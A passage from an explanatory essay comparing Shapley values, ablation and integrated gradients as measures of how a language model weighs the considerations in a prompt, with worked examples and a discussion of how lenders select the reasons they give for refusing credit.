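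The toll has the largest weight in the additive score, 5 against 3 for each attraction, but it gets the smallest credit for the verdict. It changes the verdict in only two of the six orders, those where it comes between the two attractions, while each attraction changes the verdict in four.

The credits for the verdict also barely depend on how much the considerations weigh. The toll gets 0 if it takes away less than 3, −1/3 if it takes away at least 3 but less than 6, and −2/3 if it takes away 6 or more. With Nair's original strengths of 20, 15 and 25, the film and the restaurant still get 2/3 each, even though the film is the stronger reason.

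Probability is another natural scale. The model's probability of recommending the crossing is 50% when it knows nothing and about 73% when it knows all three facts, which leaves about 0.23 to divide. The same calculation then gives a third list of credits:

| What the credits divide | Film | Restaurant | Toll | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of recommending "cross" | 3 | 3 | −5 | 1 |
| Probability of recommending "cross" | 0.38 | 0.38 | −0.53 | 0.23 |
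| Verdict | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1 |

All three rows describe the same model and the same facts. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method works with classifiers that output probabilities and with those that output only 0 or 1. Watson notes in *Rational Shapley Values* (2022) that explanations of classifiers typically use log-odds. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Sarpong and Commey likewise treat a classifier's raw score, before conversion into a probability, as the output to be explained.

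Log-odds seem better for measuring weight in this example. The credits for the verdict measure how often a consideration is decisive, which is useful to know but differs from how strongly it counts. However, the log-odds credits recover the weights only because the example makes the considerations add up on that scale. A real language model's considerations might not add up on any familiar scale, and the Shapley formula doesn't determine which scale to use.

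### Four axioms and a theorem

Shapley didn't defend his rule by saying that averaging over orders is intuitive. He laid down conditions that any acceptable rule should meet and proved that only one rule meets them. In the version that Štrumbelj and Kononenko use, there are four:

- Efficiency requires the credits to add up to *v* of the full set.
- Symmetry requires equal credits for two considerations if they make the same difference to every set that contains neither.
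- The null player axiom (or dummy axiom) requires a credit of 0 for a consideration that makes no difference to any set.
- Additivity requires that if one score is the sum of two others, each consideration's credit for the sum is the sum of its credits for the two.

Shapley himself stated three axioms, because his version of efficiency also covers null players, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* shows.

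A small example shows why the axioms leave only one rule. Suppose a friend's relief from pain would add 10 to a choice score, a stranger's education would add 6, and the two together would add 14, 2 less than their sum. This score is the sum of three simpler ones. The first is 10 whenever the relief is present, and the null player axiom and efficiency give all of it to the relief. The second is 6 whenever the education is present, and all of it goes to the education for the same reason. The third is −2 when both are present and otherwise 0. The two benefits are interchangeable here, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets −1. Additivity then requires 10 − 1 = 9 for the relief and 6 − 1 = 5 for the education. Any *v* is a sum of simple scores like these, however many considerations there are, so the axioms always determine the credits.

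Averaging gives the same answer. The relief adds 10 if it comes first and 14 − 6 = 8 if it comes second.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko present the axioms as attempts to capture fair division. But a consideration, such as a promise, can't be treated unfairly the way a player can. The axioms therefore need a different defence when the "players" are considerations, and some are easier to defend than others.

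### Should a philosopher of reasons accept the axioms?

Efficiency assumes that there is a total to divide with nothing left over. A choice score meets this assumption by construction, but the strengths of reasons may not. In Sher's example, which Nair quotes, a treatment would prolong your life by at least one year and also by at least two. Suppose these facts add 1 and 2 to a model's score when given separately, and 2 when given together. The Shapley credits are 0.5 for "at least one year" and 1.5 for "at least two years". They correctly count the shared year only once, but they do so by splitting it between the two facts. It is hard to believe that "at least two years" becomes a weaker reason for the treatment when someone also mentions a fact that follows from it.

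A philosopher could accept efficiency for reasons that meet the conditions of Tucker's Restricted Addition, because the weights of those reasons add up. For overlapping or derivative reasons, efficiency is better understood as a rule for dividing the score than as a claim about how the reasons' weights combine.

Symmetry is more plausible. If two facts would always make the same difference to a choice, it would be odd to say that one matters more. But holists can object. A model might favour helping an animal only if the prompt includes both the fact that the animal is sentient and the fact that the help would make it better off. The two facts make the same difference, so they get equal credit, yet many holists would say that only the benefit is a reason and that sentience is an enabler. Symmetry is reasonable if credit measures how much the output depends on a fact, but less so if it measures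 how much the fact directly favours an option.

The null player axiom seems undeniable, since a fact that never changes the score in any combination can hardly have influenced it. But whether a consideration is a null player can depend on the scale. If the toll lowered the log-odds by only 2, the film or the restaurant alone would be enough to justify paying it. The toll would never change the verdict, so its credit on that scale would be 0, even though it would still be a reason against crossing. On the log-odds scale, its credit would be −2. The axiom is acceptable here, but the verdict is a poor choice of score.

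Additivity concerns sums of whole games. For instance, if a company adds the log-odds from two models to get a combined recommendation, it is natural to add each consideration's credits too. The axiom doesn't imply that the reasons within a single game add up, so heat and rain are no objection to it. The verdict in the toll case isn't a sum of separate contributions from the film, the restaurant and the toll, but its Shapley credits still satisfy additivity.

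Additivity is less natural when there is only one model. In the relief and education example, the proof used a score that is −2 when both benefits are present and 0 otherwise, though nobody supposed that the model computes it. The two benefits are interchangeable in that artificial score but not in the original one, where relief is worth more. One might reasonably think that more of the reduction should come from the larger benefit. A proportional rule would divide the 14 in the ratio 10 to 6, giving 8.75 and 5.25. Additivity excludes this rule, and it isn't obvious why a theory of reasons should exclude it.

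Kumar and colleagues similarly argue that the sum of two games isn't especially meaningful, and they note that game theorists have called the axiom "mathematically convenient". The axiom is open to question even when the players are people, because they might play a combination of two games differently from how they would play each one separately.

But additivity can't be dropped without a replacement. Kumar and colleagues describe a rule that satisfies the other three axioms by giving null players nothing and dividing the total equally among everyone else. In the toll case, it would divide the log-odds of 1 into credits of 1/3 each for the film, the restaurant and the toll, even though having to pay $25 is a reason not to cross the bridge.

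Lundberg and Lee rely on a different condition, which they call consistency. If a model changes so that a consideration adds at least as much to every set as it did before, its credit must not go down. They credit H. P. Young with a 1985 proof that a similar condition can replace additivity in the theorem. Equal division violates consistency. If the film's contribution rose from 3 to 9, the total would be 7 and the toll's share would rise from 1/3 to 7/3, even though the toll would still take 5 away from every set. Reversing that change would lower the toll's share, which consistency forbids.

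Consistency is easier than additivity to interpret as a claim about reasons, since it concerns how credit should change when a consideration matters more. It also excludes the proportional rule, which makes one consideration's credit depend on how large the others are. If relief were worth 20 and the total were 24, education would still add 6 alone and 4 after relief, but its proportional share would rise from 5.25 to about 5.5. So a philosopher who wants the larger benefit to bear more of the reduction must also reject consistency. The disagreement is then about whether a consideration's weight depends only on the differences it makes.

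Another worry is that the axioms apply to every possible game, including many that have nothing to do with the model. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, shows that they need to apply only to games built by adding and subtracting the original game and its subgames, which involve only some of the players. In Ruth's case, a subgame would be her prompt with some of the facts permanently left out. Neyman's result removes the irrelevant games, but it doesn't explain why a player's credit in a sum of games should equal the sum of its credits in each game.

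### Other ways of dividing the score

In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) argue that it is debatable whether the axioms are relevant to attribution. They distinguish choosing *v* from choosing how to summarise all its values in one number per input. The axioms govern only the summary, and no summary can correct a poorly chosen *v*. In the toll case, for example, the credits for log-odds, for probability and for the verdict all satisfy the same four axioms. Il Idrissi and colleagues keep only efficiency, because it connects the credits to the quantity the researcher wants to explain. They then describe two large families of efficient rules, each of which includes the Shapley value.

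The Weber set is a family of rules that average over orders but may treat some orders as more probable than others. If the toll always comes last, the credits for the verdict are 1/2 for each attraction and 0 for the toll. If the toll always comes between the attractions, the credits are 1 for each attraction and −1 for the toll. The Shapley value treats all orders as equally probable. A researcher who knows that some inputs cause others might prefer orders that put causes before their effects, as Frye and colleagues have proposed. When a model receives all the facts in one prompt, it is harder to find a reason to favour any order. Equal probabilities are then a sensible default, but they are a convention the researcher adopts rather than a finding about the model.

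The rules in the other family, the Harsanyi set, start from what each combination contributes beyond its parts. For the verdict, the film and the restaurant contribute 1 each and the toll contributes 0. Together the film and the restaurant give 1 instead of 2, so that pair contributes −1. Pairing either one with the toll gives 0 instead of 1, so each of those pairs also contributes −1. These six contributions sum to −1, but the verdict with all three facts is 1, so the full combination contributes 2.

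The Shapley value divides each contribution equally among the members of the combination. The toll gets half of −1 twice and a third of 2, which again comes to −1/3. Other rules in the family divide the contributions unequally. One could give the toll all of both negative contributions from its pairs and none of the 2, for a credit of −2. Another could do the reverse, for a credit of 2, which would make the toll a powerful reason for crossing even though adding it never changes the verdict in favour of crossing. The credits would still sum to 1, so efficiency alone is too weak for a measure of weight. Weighted orders can't give the toll a positive credit, because they average changes that are all 0 or −1.

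Il Idrissi and colleagues recommend choosing among these rules to suit the purpose, and they give an example where the Shapley value does badly. A model adds two independent inputs and ignores a third, which is correlated with the first. The task is to divide the variance of the output (how much it varies across cases) among the three inputs. If the correlation is 0.8, their formulas give Shapley credits of 34%, 50% and 16%. The ignored input isn't a null player because it helps predict the output, even though the model doesn't use it. Another rule, which they call proportional marginal effects, gives 50%, 50% and 0%. That rule is clearly better for finding out which inputs the model uses, but someone who wants to know which inputs carry information about the output might prefer the Shapley credits.

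Sarpong and Commey think that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That seems too permissive when the credits are supposed to be weights. A rule that counts the toll in favour of crossing is wrong whichever axioms one prefers. But the case for choosing the Shapley value over the more reasonable alternatives, or for choosing one of them over it, is much weaker than the word "unique" suggests.

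### The cost of considering every set

Three considerations form 8 sets, counting the empty one, so a researcher can test every version of the prompt. Each further consideration doubles the number, and twenty form 1,048,576. Watson notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard. Roughly, this means that nobody knows a method that is fast for all models, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Some models allow shortcuts. Lundberg and Lee point out that for a linear model with independent inputs, each credit is the input's coefficient times the input's difference from its average.

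For other models, researchers usually estimate the credits by sampling. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's procedure picks an order at random, fills in the unknown inputs at random, and records how the output changes when the input of interest takes its actual value. The average over many repetitions has no systematic error and becomes more precise with more samples. In the worst case, about 65,000 samples per input are enough for 99% of the estimates to be within 0.01 of the true credit, regardless of the number of inputs. This guarantee applies only to outputs between 0 and 1, so it doesn't cover log-odds.

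In practice, fewer samples are often enough. In Štrumbelj and Kononenko's tests, about 1,000 samples per input gave reasonably small errors, and more than 10,000 gave estimates very close to the exact credits. Most explanations took less than a minute on a laptop of the time, but explaining one prediction of a slow model with 279 inputs took over an hour.

Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates all the credits together. It evaluates the model on a sample of sets and fits a linear equation with one coefficient per input, giving the most weight to sets that contain almost none or almost all of the inputs. With the right weights, the coefficients are the Shapley values. The method reaches similar accuracy with fewer evaluations than sampling each input separately.

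Using each order for every consideration also saves effort. Going through one order of twenty facts requires scoring 21 versions of the prompt and gives one sampled change for each fact. A thousand random orders therefore need at most 21,000 versions instead of over a million. If the researcher has to estimate the log-odds by running each version repeatedly, the number of runs is many times larger, and the randomness of the model's answers adds to the sampling error.

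## Would ablation, integrated gradients or another baseline give the same weights?

A researcher who can't test thousands of prompts might use ablation, which means removing or neutralising one consideration and recording how the choice score changes. With twenty facts, deleting one at a time takes only 21 versions of the prompt, the full one and twenty with a single fact missing. The researcher can also start with a prompt that contains none of the facts and add a single fact.

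### Removing one fact and adding one fact

In the earlier example, the friend's relief from pain adds 10 to a choice score by itself, the stranger's education adds 6 by itself, and the two together add 14. Removing the relief lowers the score from 14 to 6, a difference of 8. Removing the education lowers it from 14 to 10, a difference of 4. Adding each benefit to an empty prompt gives 10 and 6 instead. The removal differences sum to 12 and the addition differences sum to 16, so neither pair adds up to the combined effect of 14.

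The Shapley values of 9 and 5 lie exactly halfway between. Two considerations, *i* and *j*, have only two orders, and *i* comes first in one and last in the other. Therefore

credit of *i* = ½ *v*({*i*}) + ½ (*v*({*i*, *j*}) − *v*({*j*})).

The first term is half of what *i* adds to the empty set, and the second is half of what removing *i* takes away from the full set.

With three or more considerations, the Shapley value also counts how the verdict changes when a consideration is added after some of the others but before the rest. Both kinds of ablation leave out these intermediate changes. In the toll case, the verdict with all three facts is to cross, and deleting the toll doesn't change it. Adding the toll to an empty prompt leaves the verdict at 0. Both ablations therefore give the toll 0, but its Shapley credit is −1/3 because of the intermediate changes.

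On the log-odds scale, where the facts in the toll case add up, both kinds of ablation give −5, the same as the Shapley value. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) states more generally that, for a linear model and a baseline of zero, ablation by removal and several other methods all produce the exact Shapley values. The methods can differ only if the considerations interact.

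Coercion and promising interact strongly. Let *p* be 1 if Ruth promised and 0 if she didn't, and let *c* be 1 if the friend coerced her and 0 if he didn't. Suppose a model's choice score is 4*p*(1 − *c*). A free promise then scores 4 and everything else scores 0. For a prompt with a coerced promise, the methods give these numbers:

| Method | Promise | Coercion | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one fact | 0 | −4 | −4 |
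| Adding one fact | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The score is 0 both with the two facts and without them, so the weights should sum to 0, and only the Shapley values do. But adding or deleting one fact always moves the score by 4 or by nothing, never by 2. Kumar and colleagues object to Shapley values on this ground. The formula averages the effect of changing one input in the case at hand with other differences, and they doubt that averaging every possible contrast gives a sensible summary. They cite a survey by Tim Miller, which found that people explain an event by contrasting it with one particular alternative and regard some contrasts as more meaningful than others.

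Kumar and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a beetle's wings grow unusually long if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. Suppose the temperature is right and the beetle has both mutations. Lipton holds that the temperature is the better explanation, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. Ablation by removal fits this view, with weights of 1 for the temperature and 0 for each mutation. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. Kumar and colleagues consider any such split fundamentally at odds with Lipton's view. That seems too strong, since the temperature's Shapley value is still four times that of each mutation.

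Removing a fact directly tests whether the model would have advised Ruth differently without it, and averaging can only make the result less clear. But removal is a worse measure of weight than averaging, because it misses reasons that duplicate each other, like the two for vacuuming early.

### Adding up sensitivities

Ablation treats a consideration as present or absent. A neural network allows finer tests, because its inputs are numbers that a researcher can change by small amounts. The gradient lists the rate at which the output changes with each input. In a linear model these rates are the coefficients, so one possible measure of an input's contribution is its rate at the actual input multiplied by its value.

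Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how the gradient can fail as a measure of an input's weight. In their example, the output depends on a single input, *x*. It rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, so it gives *x* no weight even though *x* alone determines the output.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to add up the gradient along the whole way from a baseline to the actual input. Write *F* for the model's output, *x* for the actual input and *x*′ for the baseline. Then

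credit of *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ at the point *x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)] d*α*.

As *α* goes from 0 to 1, the point moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average sensitivity to input *i* along that line, and the bracket in front is how far input *i* moves. In the example, *x* moves by 2, and the sensitivity is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The credit is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, which is correct.

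The credits always add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′). Sundararajan and colleagues call this completeness, and it is the same requirement as efficiency for Shapley values. It holds because each small step along the line changes the output by the sum of the changes due to each input, and the steps add up to the whole change.

Integrated gradients doesn't need a separate calculation for every set of inputs. It approximates the integral with a limited number of steps along the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5%. They advise developers to check that the credits add up to the right total and to take more steps if they don't. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the error in the total is exactly the error in approximating the integral. Errors in individual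 credits can cancel, so a correct total doesn't guarantee that each credit is correct.

### Two functions

For the cancelled promise, the score is 4*p*(1 − *c*), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). On the straight line between them, *p* and *c* both equal *α*. The sensitivity to the promise is 4(1 − *c*) = 4(1 − *α*), which falls steadily from 4 to 0 and averages 2. The sensitivity to coercion is −4*p* = −4*α*, which averages −2. The integrated gradients credits are therefore 2 for the promise and −2 for coercion, the same as the Shapley values.

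Suppose that a model counts a promise only if the friend still wants the help. Let *q* be 1 if he does and 0 if he doesn't, and let the score be *p*²*q*. With *p* and *q* both equal to *α*, the sensitivity to the promise is 2*pq* = 2*α*², which averages 2/3. The sensitivity to the friend's wish is *p*² = *α*², which averages 1/3. So integrated gradients give the promise twice as much credit as the wish.

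The Shapley value gives each fact 1/2. Neither fact raises the score by itself, and the two together raise it by 1, so whichever is added last gets the 1. Ablation and Shapley values use only the four combinations in which each fact is fully present or fully absent, and in those combinations *p*²*q* equals *pq*, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. For *pq*, integrated gradients would also give 1/2 each. The extra credit it gives the promise for *p*²*q* comes entirely from how the function behaves at points like (½, ½), where Ruth has half promised and the friend half wants her help.

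### Why the path matters

The straight line is one of many paths from the baseline to the input. Another path raises *p*, the promise, to its full value before changing *q*, the wish. The score stays at 0 while *p* rises, then climbs to 1 as *q* rises, so the wish gets all the credit. If the wish is brought in first, the promise gets all the credit. Each reason's Shapley value is its average credit over these two paths, which run along the edges of the square instead of across it.

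Curved paths give still other weights. If *q* rises steadily but *p* follows *α*², so that the promise lags behind and then catches up, the promise gets 4/5 and the wish 1/5. If the wish lags in the same way instead, each gets 1/2. All of these sets of weights sum to 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the simplest path and the only one that always treats symmetric inputs alike. In *pq*, for example, the inputs are interchangeable, but a path on which the promise lags behind the other input would give them unequal credit. They acknowledge that some methods that average over several paths, including the Shapley value, also satisfy their axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that later work criticised their proof of uniqueness.

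The straight-line path in integrated gradients has an older justification in economics. In 1974, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players, each contributing a negligible amount. Economists use the resulting rule, Aumann-Shapley pricing, to share the cost of a project among the participants whose demands it meets. They imagine all the demands growing from zero in fixed proportion to one another, and charge each participant the marginal cost of each increase in its own demand. Integrated gradients apply this rule to a model's output instead of a cost.

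Splitting the considerations into parts shows how the two values are related. Suppose the promise and the wish each arrive in two halves, and we treat the four halves as separate players. The halves can arrive in six equally likely patterns. The promise gets 0 if both its halves come first and 1 if both come last. Its average over all six patterns is 7/12, compared with 1/2 when each fact arrived whole. If we split the facts into thousands of pieces and shuffle them, nearly every order brings in the promise and the wish at about the same rate. Such orders stay close to the straight line, so the promise's credit approaches 2/3.

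The points between the baseline and the input are sometimes meaningful. Suppose Ruth is free for 1 hour, the move needs 3 hours of work, and a model's score for going is the smaller of the two numbers. From a baseline of 0 hours for both, integrated gradients give all the credit for the score of 1 to Ruth's free time, because it is the smaller number at every point after the baseline. The Shapley value gives 1/2 to each, because the score would be 0 if either number were 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss this function in general terms, say that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective". But the choice can depend on what we want to know. If we want to know what limited the score, that favours integrated gradients, because an extra hour of free time would raise the score and an extra hour of work wouldn't. Equal credit is more sensible if we want to know what was necessary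 for the score to be above 0.

### Half a promise

The halfway point between a promise and no promise is less clear. Ruth might have said she would probably come. She might have promised to help for half the day, or there might be a 50% chance that she promised at all. A model could reasonably treat these cases differently, for instance by giving "probably" almost no weight and the half-day promise half the weight of a full one.

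Even after we settle on one of these meanings, we have to decide which number to give it. Suppose "I'll probably come" counts as *p* = ½ and the score is *p*²*q*. We could instead measure the strength of a promise by *r* = *p*², so that the same words count as ¼ and the score becomes *rq*. Integrated gradients then give 1/2 to each fact instead of 2/3 and 1/3, even though the model responds to every sentence as before. The Shapley value doesn't depend on this choice, because it never uses the points in between. The choice is open for promises because, unlike free hours, they have no unit of measurement to settle it.

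In practice, researchers who apply integrated gradients to text use embeddings instead of a scale of this kind. An embedding is the long list of numbers a language model receives for each word or piece of a word. Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline in which all these numbers are zero, and they multiply every embedding by *α* along the path. A sentence's credit is the sum of the credits of all the numbers in its embeddings. Halfway along the path, the model receives half the embedding of "promised". This is usually not the embedding of any word, and the model may not respond to it as it would to "I'll probably come".

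Sundararajan and colleagues admit that the zero baseline isn't a valid input to a text model. They say it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents unimportance. That supports treating zero as a neutral starting point, but it doesn't give meaning to the points between zero and the actual input. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, avoid integrated gradients when they explain a model's reading of financial text, because the method assumes continuous inputs, whereas words are discrete and turning them into numbers may not preserve the relations between them.

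The method can still be useful for text. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they call for. It showed that the network correctly linked "how many" with numerical answers, but also treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. A developer would want to know about this even if half of "charles" has no clear meaning. But to rank Ruth's promise against her friend's need, a researcher needs to trust the sizes of the credits, which depend on the path.

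Shapley values can also require running the network on combinations of actual and baseline inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that these combinations may be very different from anything in its training data, and speculate that this could distort the credits. With sentences, though, a person can at least read each combination and judge whether it makes sense.

### What counts as absence

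All the credits so far depend on a baseline with no promise and no coercion. We could compare the coerced promise with other cases instead:

| Baseline | Its score | Promise | Coercion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise, no coercion | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Promise, no coercion | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Coercion, no promise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same weights in every row. They must do so in the second and third rows, because only one fact differs from the baseline and completeness assigns the whole change to that fact.

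The first row compares the prompt with one in which there was neither a promise nor coercion. The second compares it with one in which she promised freely, to explain why the coerced promise scored lower. Coercion gets −4 and the promise gets 0, because both cases contain a promise. The third compares it with one in which she refused to promise, to explain why the coerced promise scored no higher. The promise gets 0 again, this time because the model gives a coerced promise no force. All three rows are accurate, but none gives the weight of the promise in general.

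Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline because people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. They recommend a baseline that scores near zero and conveys no signal, such as a black image for an object-recognition network. This standard suits someone who wants to explain the whole output. By that standard, the second row would be a bad choice because its baseline scores 4. But if Ruth is asking why the threat matters, the free promise is the comparison she has in mind.

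A consideration can also be absent from a prompt in more than one way. The prompt may not mention coercion, or it may say that the friend put no pressure on Ruth, and a model might respond differently to the two. Deleting a sentence doesn't always remove the consideration it states. If Ruth's prompt says "I promised him" and "he got the promise by threatening me", the second sentence still implies the promise after the first is deleted. To test the threat without the promise, a researcher has to rewrite the second sentence, perhaps as "he threatened me, but I refused to promise anything".

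Chen and Guo handle absence by replacing phrases. They use baseline Shapley, a version of the Shapley value that Sundararajan and Amir Najmi proposed in 2020, in which each absent input takes its value from a chosen baseline. In one example, FinBERT, a language model for financial text, gives a sentence about a company's strong earnings for the quarter a score of about 0.94, on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The baseline sentence omits "strong", replaces "earnings" with "financial statement", and scores about −0.04. The credits are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter", which add up to 0.98, the difference between the two scores.

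The small credit for "earnings" means that the word is only slightly more positive than "financial statement". It would probably have received much more credit if the replacement had been "losses". Chen and Guo also prove that if a phrase never lowers the score relative to its replacement, whatever the rest of the text contains, its credit can't be negative, because the credit is an average of the differences in score between the two. This guarantee is useful, but it applies to the phrase and its replacement as a pair.

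### Averaging over other cases

If no single baseline is the obvious choice, we can compare the case with many. Suppose that, of ten earlier prompts, five had no promise and no coercion, four had a free promise, and one had a coerced promise. We can compute the Shapley credits for Ruth's coerced promise against each of the ten and average them. The five prompts with neither feature give credits of 2 for the promise and −2 for coercion, the four with a free promise give 0 and −4, and the one with a coerced promise gives 0 and 0. The averages are 1 for the promise and −2.6 for coercion.

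These sum to −1.6, which is Ruth's score of 0 minus the average score of 1.6. The question is now why this prompt scored 0 instead of the average. Kumar and colleagues point out that there may be no case with the average output, so the average may not be what anyone expected. In this example every prompt scores either 0 or 4, so no prompt can score 1.6.

Averaging against each case in turn gives an interventional average. The researcher fixes one fact and takes the other facts from the comparison cases, even if those values rarely occur with the fixed one. A conditional average instead uses only cases that share the known facts. If we know only that Ruth promised, the interventional average combines her promise with the coercion status of all ten prompts. Nine of those were free of coercion, so the expected score is 4 × 9/10 = 3.6. The conditional average uses only the five prompts with a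 promise. Four of those were free of coercion, so the expected score is 4 × 4/5 = 3.2. The conditional credits are 0.8 for the promise and −2.4 for coercion.

The difference is small here, but it can matter a lot for a fact that the model ignores. An interventional average always gives such a fact 0, but a conditional average can give it credit if it is correlated with a fact that the model uses, as in the example from Il Idrissi and colleagues.

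Kumar and colleagues report disagreement about whether a conditional or an interventional average is right. Philip Adler and colleagues count indirect influence as real influence, because it can reveal that a model uses one feature as a stand-in for another. In redlining, for example, a lender that never looks at race can still discriminate by using the applicant's neighbourhood. Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly find it paradoxical to give credit to an input that has no effect on the output. Both views are reasonable, because a conditional average measures what an observer can learn about the output from a fact, while an interventional average measures what the model does with the fact. Only the interventional average seems suitable for measuring the weights in a model's choice.

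Conditional averages also depend on how many versions of a fact the researcher counts. Suppose an application mentions the stranger's education twice in different words, and each mention implies the other. If we count the mentions as one consideration, relief gets 9 and education gets 5, as before. If we count them as two, a formula that Kumar and colleagues derive gives about 8.7 to relief and 2.7 to each mention of education, about 5.3 in all. The weight shifts slightly towards the fact that appears twice, although the model and the benefits are the same. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same model could reach different figures if only one included a feature that duplicates a sensitive one.

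Interventional averages have a different problem, because they can require combinations of inputs that never occur. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three inputs, the third of which is always the product of the first two. Fixing the first two and drawing the third from other cases almost always breaks that rule. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its response to them may reveal little about how it handles real ones. Kumar and colleagues cite Dylan Slack and colleagues, who exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated on realistic cases but appeared unbiased on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP generates. Kernel SHAP is vulnerable because its algorithm assumes that the inputs are independent and so computes interventional averages, even though Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by conditional ones.

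Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. The problem is less serious with a handful of facts in a prompt than with a table of correlated data, because a researcher can write out every combination, check that each describes a possible situation, and state the baseline in words.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders face the same choice when they refuse an application because of a credit score. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require them to disclose the principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that administers the rule, publishes an official commentary on it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* describes two acceptable ways of selecting the reasons:

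- Find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the minimum passing score.
- Find the factors on which they fell furthest below the average for all applicants.

A lender may also use any other method that gives results substantially similar to those of either method. The commentary doesn't set a specific number of reasons, but it says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

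The CFPB amended other parts of Regulation B in 2026. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises a final rule of April 22, which removed liability for policies that are neutral on their face but have discriminatory effects, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, lists the same three subjects and an effective date of July 21. A second rule, of May 1, dropped the reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, but this reporting is separate from what lenders must tell applicants. Two organisations sued over the April changes on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them.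 None of these descriptions mentions the method for selecting reasons, so the two comparisons probably still apply.

They can produce different reasons. Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and requires 100 to pass. An applicant gets 65:

| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 35 | 5 | 60 | 30 |
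| Income | 20 | 40 | 20 | 42 | 22 |
| Length of residence | 15 | 26 | 11 | 28 | 13 |
| Total | 65 | 101 | 36 | 130 | 65 |

If the lender states two reasons, they are income and length of residence when the applicant is compared with people who barely pass, and payment history and income when the comparison is with applicants in general. Payment history goes from the least important factor to the most important because people who barely pass also tend to have poor payment histories. The applicant's history is normal for that group but much worse than that of applicants in general.

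The lender's scoring and the formula are the same in both comparisons. Because the score is a sum of points, each shortfall is a Shapley value with its sign reversed, calculated with an interventional average over the comparison group. The Shapley axioms give no reason to choose one comparison group over the other.

Under the commentary, the stated reasons must be accurate and include every principal one, but whether payment history is a principal reason here depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Comparing the applicant with people who barely passed seems closer to answering "Why did you refuse me when you accepted others?" Comparing the applicant with all applicants shows where this applicant is unusual, even if many successful applicants share the same weakness.

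Neither list tells the applicant how to get the loan. Someone who raised income and length of residence to the averages just above the pass mark would have 30 + 40 + 26 = 96 points, and the lender would refuse again. Kumar and colleagues show that credits can also mislead people about which way to change an input. In their example, the score is 2 − (*x* − 1)², which averages 0 across people. Somebody with *x* = 1 gets the highest possible score, 2, and their input gets a credit of 2. Since their *x* is above the average of 0, they might conclude that raising it further would help, but any change would lower their score.

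## Can additive credits show enabling, amplifying and defeat?

In the invented model of Ruth's case, the promise adds 2 to the choice score unless her friend made a threat, and his need adds 1 whatever else the prompt contains. On the full prompt, the Shapley value gives the promise 1, the threat −1 and the need 1. The need's credit is correct, but the promise adds nothing when the threat is present, and the threat has no weight of its own.

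A simpler model that adds up weights of 1 for the promise, −1 for the threat and 1 for the need would get the same credits. In that model the threat is a mild reason to stay at home, whereas in the original it cancels the promise. Somebody who saw only the credits couldn't tell which model had advised Ruth.

### Seven pairs of considerations

Smaller cases show how often this happens. For two considerations, *i* and *j*, rearranging the earlier Shapley formula gives

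credit of *i* = ½ *v*({*i*, *j*}) + ½ (*v*({*i*}) − *v*({*j*})).

Each consideration gets half the joint score, plus half the difference between its separate score and the other's. The table applies this to seven pairs. The scores are invented, and positive numbers favour the act.

| Pair | *v*(first) | *v*(second) | *v*(both) | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A promise, and the coercion that disables it | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 and −2 |
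| A promise, and an independent reason against | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 and −2 |
| A benefit to a creature, and the sentience that enables it | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 and 2 |
| Two duplicate reasons, either of them sufficient | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 and 2 |
| Two independent reasons | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 and 2 |
| A person's need, and your being the only one around, which amplifies it | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3.5 and 1.5 |
| Heat and rain, as reasons about running | −3 | −3 | −2 | −1 and −1 |

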